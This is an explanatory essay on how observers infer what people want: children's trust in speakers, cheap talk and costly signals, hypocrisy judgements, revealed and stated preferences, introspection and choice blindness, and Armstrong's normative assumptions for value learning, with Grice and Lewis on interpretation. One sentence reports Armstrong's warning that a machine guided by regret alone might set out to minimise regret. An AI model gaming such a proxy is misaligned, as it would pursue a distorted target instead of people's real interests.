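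A speaker's past accuracy is often a better guide than how confident she sounds. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, found that 96 children aged 4 and 5 preferred to believe a confident speaker over a hesitant one. When the hesitant speaker had been right before and the confident one had been wrong, older children were more likely than younger ones to favour the hesitant speaker.

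Children seem to take longer to learn to doubt a claim because it serves the speaker. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes work by Mills and Keil (2005) that tested this with stories. In one, the result of a race is unclear, and a runner has something to gain by claiming to have won but not by claiming to have lost. Children aged about seven and older were more doubtful of self-serving claims, while the youngest, aged about six, were more inclined to believe them.

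When six-year-olds knew that a claim was false, they were more likely to call it a lie if it helped the speaker and a mistake if it did not. They could therefore use motives to explain a known falsehood, although they did not yet use them to suspect that a claim was false. Only the 12-year-olds often chose bias as the explanation, meaning that the speaker was swayed by wanting the claim to be true but did not intend to deceive. *Developing the Bias Blind Spot* reports that children as young as 7 think other people are more prone to bias than they are.

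Flattering self-descriptions raise similar doubts. In 2005 Heyman and Legare found that 10- and 11-year-olds were more sceptical than 6- and 7-year-olds of what people say about their own desirable traits, such as being honest or clever. In *When Honesty Meets Modesty*, a 2026 study, Chinese children and adults compared two people who had performed equally well, one of whom told the truth while the other boasted falsely. Both age groups judged the truth-teller to be warmer and more competent, but they knew how well each person had done, so the study doesn't show whether they could detect a false boast.

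### Two faces at a basketball game

People can mislead others with their facial expressions as well as their words. Wu and Schulz (2017), in *What do you really think?*, told children about Tom, who watches his old friend Bryan play in a basketball game. The Tigers beat the Lions. Tom either smiles when Bryan can see him and looks sad behind Bryan's back, or looks sad when Bryan can see him and smiles behind his back. The children had to say which team Tom supported and which one Bryan played for.

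If the Tigers beat the Lions and Tom smiles at Bryan but then looks sad, Tom presumably wanted the Lions to win. His smile also suggests that Bryan plays for the Tigers and wanted them to win, since Tom would have no reason to fake happiness in front of someone who had just lost.

Nine- and 10-year-olds answered both questions better than chance, but 7- and 8-year-olds did not. When Wu and Schulz showed the private expression first, so that children didn't have to reinterpret a face they had already seen, 7- and 8-year-olds succeeded too, but 5- and 6-year-olds still did not. Each age group had only 16 children in each experiment. In *Understanding Social Display Rules*, Wu and Schulz (2019) followed this up with a study of 211 children aged 7 to 10 that focused on what the onlooker wants.

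### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. "I want to save" and the request to unlock the blue door are both examples. Cheap talk can be very informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, as they did in the maze. In 1982 Crawford and Sobel worked out how much it can convey when the speaker's and listener's interests differ.

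Suppose a boy's hunger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. His father wants to give him a portion that matches it, but the boy always wants 10 more. The father can't take an exact number at face value, because a boy whose hunger was 50 would say 60. But he can believe a vaguer answer. If "a bit hungry" means less than 30 and "very hungry" means more, the father serves the middle of whichever range the boy names, which is 15 or 65.

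The boy then has no reason to lie. If his hunger is 20, he would like a portion of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so he says "a bit hungry". If it is 40, he would like 50, which is closer to 65, so he says "very hungry". At exactly 30 he would like 40, which is equally far from both. In general, the dividing line is 50 minus twice the extra amount he wants. If he always wants 25 more than his father thinks right, the line falls to 0 and nothing he says about his hunger is informative.

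A *costly signal* is an action that is worth taking only for someone who really has the trait or goal in question. The economist Michael Spence gave the standard analysis in 1973, using education as a signal to employers. Suppose Alice's sister will lend her some money if she believes that Alice wants to save, and that being believed is worth $100 to Alice. Alice could lock her savings away for a year. If she wants to save, this costs her only $20 in inconvenience, but if she wants to spend, it costs her the equivalent of $200. Only someone who wanted to save would then lock the money away:

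cost to a saver ($20) < benefit of being believed ($100) < cost to others ($200)

If the loan were worth $300 to her, she would benefit from locking up the money no matter what she wanted, so her sister would learn nothing from it.

Real signals are less clear-cut. Suppose 40% of savers would lock their money away, and so would 2% of other people. An observer starts with even odds that Alice wants to save, learns that she has locked her money away, and then sees her spend freely all weekend. The observer would still put the probability that she wants to save at 0.85, without counting anything she had said. Locking money away is strong evidence because savers are 20 times as likely as other people to do it, even though most savers don't. Ten-month-olds draw a simpler inference of this kind when they expect a figure to prefer the goal it worked harder to reach.

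Actions can take little effort too, as Tom's smile did. Effron and colleagues mention that an organisation may quiet its critics by appointing a diversity officer without doing much to diversify its workforce. They also cite a 1998 study by Westphal and Zajac in which shareholders rewarded companies that said they would reform how they were run, whether or not the companies went on to do so. The proverb would be more accurate if it compared what is hard to fake with what is easy to fake.

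### When a mismatch looks like hypocrisy

Observers may condemn a mismatch between words and actions as well as explain it. Researchers have defined hypocrisy as not practising what you preach, holding others to a stricter standard than yourself, or professing values you don't hold. Effron and colleagues argue that none of these definitions captures what most people mean by the word. They propose that people see hypocrisy when someone claims a moral benefit they haven't earned, such as looking virtuous or having the right to criticise others.

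In a study by Alicke and colleagues, 75% of students thought it was hypocritical for a tattooed mother to forbid her daughter to get a tattoo. Few people would doubt that the mother meant it. The students apparently thought she had no right to forbid it. Observers can therefore agree that someone is a hypocrite without doubting what she wants, so their agreement is poor evidence that they have inferred a goal.

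The proposal also explains why people forgive some mismatches. In a 2017 study by Jordan and colleagues, people who condemned a behaviour but readily admitted to it themselves were not penalised for the inconsistency. Effron and colleagues argue that people who admit the behaviour give up any claim to look virtuous. The admission is also evidence of weak will rather than deceit, because someone trying to mislead others about her conduct would be unlikely to confess.

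Past words can help someone whose action is open to interpretation. Effron and Monin (2010) had people read about a white executive who promoted five white employees and passed over two Black ones. When he said privately that Black people were unsuited to management, readers thought him more hypocritical if he had vocally supported racial equality. When he instead said that the two weakest performers just happened to be Black, his past support for racial equality made readers less inclined to condemn him, while past support for gender equality made no difference. Readers seem to have used his past words to work out what the ambiguous decision meant, as the inverse planning rule would suggest. A prejudiced executive could exploit this by professing support for equality.

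The reasons someone gives for a position also affect how observers judge a later change. Kreps and colleagues (2017) described a politician who first opposed gay marriage and later supported it. Readers judged the change more hypocritical if he had originally appealed to tradition than if he had cited the cost of changing government systems, even when they approved of his new position.

People don't apply these standards evenly. William Bennett, a former US education secretary who had edited *The Book of Virtues*, gambled away $1.4 million in two months. His critics said he preached virtue while practising vice. His defenders pointed out that he had never preached against gambling. Both sides knew what he had said and done, but his critics described it broadly and his defenders narrowly. In a 2014 study by Barden and colleagues, people accepted a change of heart as an explanation more readily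 from a politician on their own side, but only when the bad behaviour came before the good words. When the bad behaviour came afterwards, both supporters and opponents saw hypocrisy.

Experience may also influence who notices a mismatch. In a survey of 1,944 employees at 107 hotels, Black employees rated the same managers as less true to their word than white employees did. Simons and colleagues, who ran the survey, think experience of prejudice makes people more watchful. But a survey of opinions can't rule out that the managers broke their word to Black employees more often.

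Culture also affects the judgement. Effron and colleagues report that people in the United States, Japan and Indonesia all condemned a minor misdeed more harshly if the offender had preached against it, but the difference was largest among Americans. They suggest that Americans tend to think of virtue as something inside a person that should show in private as well as in public. In cultures that put more weight on roles, saying the right thing in public may be part of behaving well.

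People also underestimate how harshly others will judge them for contradicting their own words. In unpublished work by Effron and Kakkar, participants recorded a video in favour of environmentalism or good time management, then wrote about a time they had failed to live up to one of these. When the failure contradicted the video, it lowered observers' opinion of them more than the participants expected. Participants knew their own excuses, but the observers may not have thought of any.

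Most of this research uses short written stories that state both what a person says and what they do. In everyday life, observers often know only one, or hear about them months apart. Researchers also usually ask participants how much blame the person deserves, which leaves open how participants would answer a plain question about what the person wants.

### What people say and what they buy

Economists face a version of this problem. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand on people's choices alone, without asking about their feelings. In this approach, later called *revealed preference*, a shopper shows that she prefers apples by buying them when she could have bought pears for the same money. Researchers using *stated preference* methods ask her which she prefers.

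The main argument for relying on choices is that people have to live with the consequences of what they choose, but not of what they say in a survey. A 2005 meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues compared what people said they would pay with what they paid when the money was real. The median stated amount was 1.35 times the real one. Stated amounts can also fail to reflect the size of the benefit. In the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Critics concluded that people were expressing general goodwill towards birds rather than valuing a particular number of them.

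The main argument for asking people what they value is that purchases don't reveal every preference. For example, nobody buys anything that shows how much they care about a coastline they will never visit. How to measure such preferences became an urgent legal question after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. In 1993, a panel that included the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that careful surveys could be reliable enough to be a starting point for assessing damages in court. The economist Jerry Hausman was still unconvinced in 2012, when he called the method "hopeless".

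In 1973, Amartya Sen argued that economists had exaggerated the difficulty of learning people's preferences by asking them and underestimated the difficulty of learning them from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports his second point, because an observer can infer a preference from a choice only by assuming something about how people choose.

Retirement saving is a real case of Alice's problem. Choi and colleagues surveyed employees at a large American company in the early 2000s, then checked the company's records. Of every 100 who answered, 68 said they were saving too little and 24 planned to save more within the next two months, but only three of those 24 did so over the following months. A strict believer in revealed preference would conclude that the other 21 didn't really want to save more.

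Thaler and Benartzi (2004) tested another explanation, that people want to save but put it off. At one company, they offered a plan to employees reluctant to follow an adviser's recommendation to save more straight away. Under the plan, employees agreed to put part of each future pay rise into their pension, and could leave at any time. About 78% joined, and their average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months.

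Many people joined the savings plan, as we would expect if many of them had wanted to save more but found it hard to start. It is hard to see why so many would have joined if they had no wish to save. How long they stayed is weaker evidence, because leaving took some effort, and the inertia that had kept them from saving more could also have kept them in the plan.

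## How well do people know and report their own aims?

Most of the employees who said they planned to save more did not do so, though they had little reason to lie to a survey. People can be sincere and still be wrong about themselves. Suppose Alice's friend asks her about the donut shop and she answers as honestly as she can. Her answer can fail in three ways:

- She may not know what caused her action. She says she went in because she was hungry, when the smell would have drawn her in even after a full meal.
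- She may be bad at predicting what she will do. She says she will walk past the shop tomorrow, and then goes in again.
- She may have had no settled preference until he asked. She says she likes glazed donuts better than plain ones, but would have said the opposite if he had put the question differently.

Psychologists have evidence of all three failures, but much of it has little bearing on whether people know what they are trying to do.

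### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the best-known case against trusting people's explanations of their own behaviour. In one experiment, 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

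In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning such pairs raised the average frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he walked past and set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Everyone who had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which doesn't help people solve the problem, credited that instead.

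Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. They argued that we explain our own behaviour by picking a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, and that we are right when that cause happens to be the real one.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that this confuses a mental process with its causes. For example, a shopper may notice that the last pair of stockings feels softest and choose it for that reason. If its position made it feel softer, she could not learn this by introspection. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position only by comparing dozens of shoppers. Her report could be a true account of how she chose, even though that pair was no softer than the others.

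The detergent experiment has a similar weakness. If 10% of students would have said "Tide" anyway, about half of those who said it did not need the word pair, and their mothers' choice of detergent may have been the right explanation. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge picking situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in general.

The shoppers knew their aim was to find the best pair, and Maier's participants knew theirs was to tie the cords together. *The Confabulated-Self Hypothesis* reviews the evidence and finds too little to tell whether people invent the goals behind their behaviour, because researchers have mostly studied other causes of behaviour. It suggests that people are often right about simple goals, such as eating to stop feeling hungry, but may overlook a goal when they have several. A woman who gives money to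 a stranger during a date may want both to help him and to impress her date, but think only of the kinder motive.

### Explaining a choice you did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) seemed to show that people can even lose track of what they chose. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. In three of these rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

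Participants pointed out only 13% of the switches at the time, and at most 26% when those they mentioned in an interview afterwards are included. They explained the switched choices with as much confidence, detail and feeling as the real ones. Some gave reasons that fitted only the rejected face, and others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn. The team called this *choice blindness*. Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, reports similar results for jam and tea. People missed at least half of the switches even between cinnamon-apple jam and bitter grapefruit.

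But people may notice a switch and say nothing. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), tested whether people keep quiet because they trust the experimenter. In the first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer and could click "I chose the other card". After the first switch, some of them saw a fake error message, and an actor posing as a researcher came to fix it, behaving either competently or incompetently. At the next switch, 44% of those who had met the incompetent researcher clicked the button, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had met neither. By the last switch, the groups no longer differed reliably.

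In the first experiment of *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the computer switched eight of their 30 choices. Participants reported 56% of the switches at the time. After the experimenters revealed the trick, they correctly identified most of the rest, which brought the total to 92%. Ten participants had said nothing during the task, and nine of them explained afterwards that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened after switches they did not report, which suggests they were surprised.

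The results were weaker with faces. In a second experiment, 23 people reported 72% of the switches, either at the time or later, but later identified only 29% of those they had not mentioned at the time. Their pupils still widened, but pupils may respond to a change that a person hasn't consciously noticed. Some choice blindness for faces is probably real, though less than the original 13% detection rate suggested.

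If Grassi and colleagues are right, people know more about their choices than they say, but that doesn't make their explanations more trustworthy. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they had not chosen. Anyone who relied on those reasons to learn what the participants liked would have been misled.

Careful questioning may help. In *A first person access*, Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) had an interviewer help people recall how they had made their choice. People who had this help detected 80% of the switches, compared with 33% for those who did not. The extra questions may also have hinted that something was wrong.

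### A hundred choices between homes

If people explain their choices only by guessing as an onlooker would, an onlooker who sees the same choices should guess about as well. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested this in studies with 1,144 people. Some made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine features, such as the size of the home or the quality of the plot. They then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. Observers saw all of one person's choices and tried to work out how much each feature had mattered to that person, with a bonus for accuracy. The researchers compared both sets of answers with weights a statistical model estimated from the choices.

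| Whose account of the weights | Average correlation, homes | Average correlation, films |
|---|---|---|
| The person who chose | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| An observer who saw every choice | 0.63 | 0.32 |

A second group choosing between homes did slightly better, at 0.86. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict this result, and the average prediction was 0.44. People were worse at describing how they had combined the features, such as whether they had relied on a single one. Between 35% and 47% got this completely right, compared with 17% expected by chance.

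The conditions favoured self-knowledge, because the features were set out in a table and people were instructed to pay attention to how they were choosing. About half of those choosing homes used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82 with those people excluded.

The study shows that people can quickly tell a listener something the listener would infer less accurately from watching them make a hundred choices. It doesn't show that people can report something their behaviour leaves open, because the model recovered the weights from behaviour by assuming certain ways of turning weights into choices.

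Other recent results are less encouraging. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024) compared what parents said mattered in a school with what their choices implied. The weights they stated would have led to a different school in 16% of cases. Their ratings of each feature's importance correlated only 0.39 on average with the weights their choices implied. That figure compares parents with one another, though, while Morris and colleagues compared features within each person. A mother may know that distance matters more to her than exam results without knowing whether it matters more to her than to other parents.

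Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that differed in nine ways. Asked which feature mattered most to them, only 12.9% named the one that their choices suggested, hardly more than the 11% expected from guessing. But 27 choices are few for estimating how much each of nine features matters to a person. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that they needed a large number. Some of Farber's participants may therefore have been right about themselves when the estimate was wrong.

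### Intentions and forecasts

Someone who says "I'm going to start running" can be reporting a real aim even if they never start. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intend and what they do, so intentions account for 28% of the variation in behaviour. For exercise, Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, found a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies of 47,548 people.

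These correlations don't show that intentions cause behaviour, because something else could influence both. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) therefore pooled 47 experiments that strengthened some people's intentions and not others'. According to McDermott, raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed behaviour by 0.36 standard deviations.

Researchers can also count how many people follow through on their intentions, an approach that *Beyond the cross‐section* traces to a 2013 meta-analysis by Rhodes and de Bruijn. In that analysis, 46% of people who intended to be physically active failed to be, while fewer than one in ten of those with no such intention were active. If exercise is typical, people who say they won't do something are more likely to be right than people who say they will.

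A failed plan is also weak evidence against a broader aim. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* distinguishes intending to reach a goal, such as getting fit, from intending to do something specific, such as exercising five times a week. Someone can give up the exercise and still want to be fit.

People are partly aware of the gap between their ideals and their actions. Sheldon and Krieger (2014), in *Walking the talk*, asked 1,992 students to rate, from 1 to 5, how important various goals were to them and how much they worked on each. For helping others, close relationships and personal growth, importance averaged 4.49 and effort 4.08. For money, image and popularity, the averages were 3.89 and 3.62. The students may have exaggerated both their ideals and their effort, but they did admit that their effort fell short.

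People predict their own behaviour especially poorly when they have to imagine a situation they are not in. Latané and Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. Nisbett and Wilson recount that participants denied being influenced by the others, and that people who only heard about the experiments predicted that the presence of others would not affect them either. Epley and Dunning reported in 2000 that 83% of students expected to buy a daffodil in a coming charity sale, but only 43% did. The students predicted that 56% of their peers would buy one, which was much closer to the actual figure.

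Hypothetical questions also leave out whatever might get in the way when the time comes, which may be one more reason people overstate what they would pay. Someone who wants to know what Alice would do might learn more by asking her what people like her usually do.

### Preferences that begin with the question

People can't report a preference they don't have. Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was best, so the shoppers had no real difference in quality to report. In other cases, people may form a preference only because they are asked about it.

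Schilbach (2020), in *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, teaches *coherent arbitrariness*, a term from a 2003 paper by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec. In their anchoring experiment, students first said whether they would pay the last two digits of their social security number, in dollars, for products such as wine and a keyboard. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy. Higher numbers led to higher offers, but nearly everyone offered more for the better of two wines. The amounts therefore seemed arbitrary even though the students ranked the wines sensibly. In 2012 Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found much weaker effects in similar experiments, so people's valuations may be more settled than the original result suggests.

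People may not notice when a preference changes. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote an essay against their own view and then moved towards the view in the essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students said they had held the new opinion all along. They were sincere but mistaken about their earlier opinion, though they may have been right about their present one.

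### Knowing your aim without watching yourself

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. She imagined a man going round town with a shopping list while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. If both lists say "butter" but the man has bought margarine, the detective has made a mistake in his record, whereas the man has made a mistake in what he bought and would be foolish to correct his list.

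On this view, when Alice says "I'm going to the café", she knows where she is going because she has decided to go there, not because she has observed which way she is walking. An observer should generally accept her sincere answer about what she is doing and what for, even if she has taken a wrong turning. Her authority does not extend to what made her want to go or whether she will get there. Anscombe distinguished "I am going to take a walk", which normally expresses an intention, from "I am going to be sick", which is normally a prediction.

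Donald Davidson gave a well-known example of how someone can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. A man who presses hard with his pen to make ten carbon copies may not know whether all ten are coming out. But he does know that he is trying to make ten, and that is what someone interested in his aims would want to find out.

Peter Carruthers takes the opposite view, that people learn their own thoughts by interpreting themselves, much as they interpret others. According to the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), the main difference is that people have extra evidence about themselves, such as inner speech and mental images. If this is right, Alice is only a well-placed observer of herself. Her answers should be good when she has recently thought about the matter in words or pictures, and poor otherwise. Like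 any observer, she would also need normative assumptions to interpret what she did.

Morris and colleagues' results fit both views. Someone who knows her priorities directly would identify them more accurately than an observer would, but so would someone who remembers thinking "too much traffic" as she chose. The results do count against the stronger claim that people can rely only on their outward behaviour and general ideas about human nature.

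### Which answers to trust

Anscombe and Carruthers would both expect people to answer some questions much better than others, and the experiments broadly agree.

| Question for Alice | How far to trust a sincere answer |
|---|---|
| "Where are you going?" | A long way |
| "Which of these two homes would you rather rent?" | Usually a long way, but less if she finds them about equally good |
| "What mattered most to you when you chose?" | Fairly far if she has just compared clear options, less otherwise |
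| "Will you exercise more next month?" | Further if she says no than if she says yes |
| "Would you help a stranger if others were standing by?" | Not far |
| "Did the order of the options influence you?" | Hardly at all |

Psychologists have seldom tested the first answer, perhaps because few people doubt it. The main evidence for it is that people who say they are going to the kitchen usually go there. Long-term aims are harder to identify, because people tend to express them as forecasts. An observer who wants to know Alice's aim should therefore ask what she wants rather than what she will do.

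## Is speech only more behaviour that needs interpreting?

When Alice tells her friend, "I was going to the café, but I gave in," her statement is an action, just as turning in at the donut shop was. Her policy therefore includes every answer she would give to any question, in private or in public. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to the whole policy, so even an observer who knew everything she would ever say could still pair her policy with any reward function.

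The degenerate pairs explain her remark as easily as her walk. On the greedy account, she wanted to say exactly those words at that moment, and on the reversed account, she wanted to say anything else. The remark gives no information about the café on either account. To learn what Alice wants by asking her, an observer therefore has to assume something about how people's words relate to their wants.

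### A sword or an iPhone

Stuart Armstrong, who proved the theorem with Mindermann, tried out one such assumption in *Normative assumptions: regret*, a 2017 blog post. In his example, a person has an even chance of getting a sword or an iPhone. Suppose it is a man, who says "I'm happy with my gift" if he gets the sword and "I'm unhappy with my gift" if he gets the iPhone. Four numbers, any of which can be negative, describe what he might want:

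- α is how much more he values getting the sword than getting the iPhone.
- β is how much he values saying he is happy rather than unhappy, whatever the gift.
- γ is the extra value he puts on saying he is happy when he has the sword.
- δ is the extra value he puts on saying he is happy when he has the iPhone.

Armstrong considers only two planners, a rational one that always takes the better option and an anti-rational one that always takes the worse. If the man is rational, saying he is happy must be worth at least zero to him when he has the sword (β + γ ≥ 0) and at most zero when he has the iPhone (β + δ ≤ 0). If he is anti-rational, the signs are the other way round:

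rational: γ ≥ −β ≥ δ

anti-rational: γ ≤ −β ≤ δ

Neither line mentions α, because he had no say in which gift he got. His behaviour, including everything he says, is compatible with his preferring either gift.

| | He prefers the sword | He prefers the iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Wants to tell the truth, and does | Wants to lie, and does |
| Anti-rational | Wants to lie, and fails | Wants to tell the truth, and fails |

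Armstrong now adds the normative assumption that people express regret accurately. This rules out the right-hand column, so the man prefers the sword. But he could still be an anti-rational man who likes the sword, wants to hide that he likes it, and blurts out the truth every time.

Someone buying him a present doesn't need to know whether he is rational or anti-rational, because he likes the sword either way. The difference matters for anything he hasn't commented on. Picking tea over coffee means he prefers tea if he is rational and coffee if he is anti-rational.

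Armstrong proposes watching more choices. Suppose the man can raise or lower his chance of getting the sword. If he tries to get it and then says he is happy with it, he has pursued what he wanted, so he was rational about that choice. He could still be rational about getting gifts and anti-rational about speaking, but that planner is more complicated, so a preference for simplicity now counts against it. Armstrong suggests repeating the experiment with variations to strengthen the case. Each repetition adds complexity to a planner that gets some choices backwards and others right in no particular pattern. Repetition counts less against a planner that reverses everything to do with speech, because one short rule covers every new case.

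Context weakens the repair further. A man unwrapping a present in front of a beloved but formal relative may say he is happy with it, almost whatever it is. An accurate rule would need a long list of situations in which to believe him, and simplicity is little help in choosing between such lists. A commenter on the post adds that some people regret every choice they make, so their regret is no evidence of their preferences. Armstrong also warns that a machine guided by regret alone might set out to minimise regret. He later wrote that newer posts had mostly superseded this one.

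### Checking answers with more answers

Researchers could ask people to label the lies and half-truths in a large collection of statements, then train a machine to discount them. In a follow-up post, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, Armstrong expects such a machine to be of some use but to fail badly in unusual cases, because the labels are just more human statements. Someone who falsely says "I am not racist" can also falsely label that statement as true. If other people do the labelling, the machine learns what one group, with its own biases, thinks of another group's honesty.

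Armstrong imagines three versions of a sale to show how people recognise a bias. In the first, a random number sways what buyers offer, as in the anchoring experiment. In the second, buyers offer more if the seller compliments them than if he insults them. The third is the same as the second, except that buyers know the exchange will be broadcast to the world. The offers could change in the same way each time, yet he would call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of the public insult perfectly rational, with the private insult somewhere in between. We assume that people care about humiliation and not about random numbers, so whether we call someone irrational depends largely on our theory of what shouldn't matter to them.

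Armstrong proposes teaching a machine the main human emotions, and the stories people tell about themselves, before it interprets their answers. He concedes that the machine would again be learning from human labels, and that his account is vague.

A reader's comment on the post points out that an account of what people care about is missing. In the *money pump*, a standard demonstration of irrationality, a woman who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea pays a little for each swap and ends up poorer, with the drink she started with. But if she enjoys swapping, she has paid for some fun. We call it a mistake because we think people don't care about swapping for its own sake. To defend that, we need to know what they do care about, and we can't learn this from her policy.

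In *Using lying to detect human values* (2018), Armstrong suggests using badly told lies as evidence of people's values. People who claim values they don't have often hesitate or grimace, even though nobody could prove them wrong. He explains that people have a model of their own values, which feel to them like facts, so lying about them produces the same signs as lying about facts. A machine could learn to detect lies about facts and then use that skill on what people say about their values.

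This partly avoids the problem with labels, because researchers can tell people to lie about which card they are holding and then check the card. Applying the results to values still requires a normative assumption, that people lie about their values in the same way they lie about cards. The method also depends on finding reliable signs of lying, and the popular belief about gaze shows how easily people can agree on an unreliable one. It would miss self-deception too, since, as a reader points out in the comments, people who claim to love animals but behave otherwise often believe what they say.

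### A photograph and a drawing

In *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1957) explains how speech differs from most other actions. He compares two ways of letting Mr X know that another man has been too familiar with his wife. A photograph of the pair would make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would inform him only if he realised that someone had drawn it to tell him something, since it might otherwise be a doodle. On Grice's account, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to affect a hearer through the hearer's recognition of that intention.

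The same contrast applies to gestures. A policeman can stop a car by standing in its way, whether or not the driver understands what he is trying to do. If he waves instead, he relies on the driver to recognise that he wants the car to stop.

If Grice is right, speech cannot replace goal inference, because understanding a speaker is a kind of goal inference. Alice's friend learns about the café from her remark because he recognises that she is trying to tell him about it. But he has an advantage over someone who only watches her walk, because a speaker, like a teacher choosing what to show, usually picks her words so that her hearer can work out her intention.

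A hearer can recognise what a speaker means without knowing why she said it. Alice might tell her sister that she wants to save, hoping that her sister will lend her money. The loan is not part of what Alice means, because Grice counts only the effect that depends directly on the hearer's recognising the speaker's intention. Here, that effect is her sister's belief that Alice wants to save. Her sister can understand the sentence and still have to work out from Alice's other behaviour whether to believe it.

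Grice concludes that we judge what people mean by their words much as we judge what they intend by their other actions. We presume that people mean what their words normally convey, just as we presume that they intend the normal consequences of their actions. When in doubt, we look for an obvious purpose. For example, a man who calls for a pump at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump. Sometimes we ask the speaker afterwards, but in hard cases the speaker may be deciding how to take the words rather than remembering what he meant, as when a philosopher explains an obscure passage in his own work.

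### Belief, desire and meaning together

In Grice's account, the hearer already knows the language. According to *Davidson's philosophy of language of the field linguist*, Donald Davidson held that nobody can identify the intentions Grice describes before interpreting the speaker's language. Davidson therefore asked how an interpreter could start without a dictionary or any knowledge of the speaker's mind, a problem he called *radical interpretation*. His teacher W. V. Quine had argued that we could never establish a uniquely correct translation by observing speakers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* reports that Davidson's radical interpretation is also subject to this indeterminacy.

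In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) calls the stranger Karl. Suppose Karl shouts "Ionlay!" when a lion appears. If he believes it is a lion and is telling the truth, the word probably means that a lion is present. But it could mean that a tiger is present, if he has mistaken the lion for a tiger or wants to mislead. The interpreter needs to know what Karl believes and wants in order to work out what he means, but Karl's words are also evidence of what he believes and wants.

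Lewis lets the interpreter know every physical fact about Karl, including what goes on in his brain and how he would behave in other circumstances. The interpreter must then find beliefs, desires and meanings that satisfy six principles as well as possible.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires roughly what we would in his place |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
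| Truthfulness | He and the people he talks to try to speak truly, and expect this of one another |
| Generativity | Finite and reasonably simple rules give the meanings of his sentences |
| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or ours |

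Lewis first treats speech as more behaviour to interpret. He would work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all of Karl's behaviour, with speech "merely included along with all the rest", and only then work out what Karl's words mean. He thought Davidson's method put too much weight on language as a display of belief and too little on what people do without words.

The account in which Alice hated every step fails both Charity and Rationalization. Lewis held that such principles implicitly define belief and desire. If so, the states this account assigns to Alice are not desires at all. Armstrong similarly treats a normative assumption as part of what defines a person's reward, not as evidence of it. This is consistent with the theorem, because the information missing from Alice's behaviour comes from what we mean by "want".

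It is less clear that these principles lead to a single answer. Lewis wrote that if someone proved that two different interpretations fitted all of them perfectly, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles. But he accepted that when nothing fits perfectly, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief, several compromises may be equally good. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson are more sceptical in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. They point out that three people with different values, each interpreting the same woman charitably, will reach different conclusions about her. They also argue that if interpreters rely on existing decision theories, either several interpretations will fit, the theory won't apply to ordinary people, or it will require information the interpreter cannot have.

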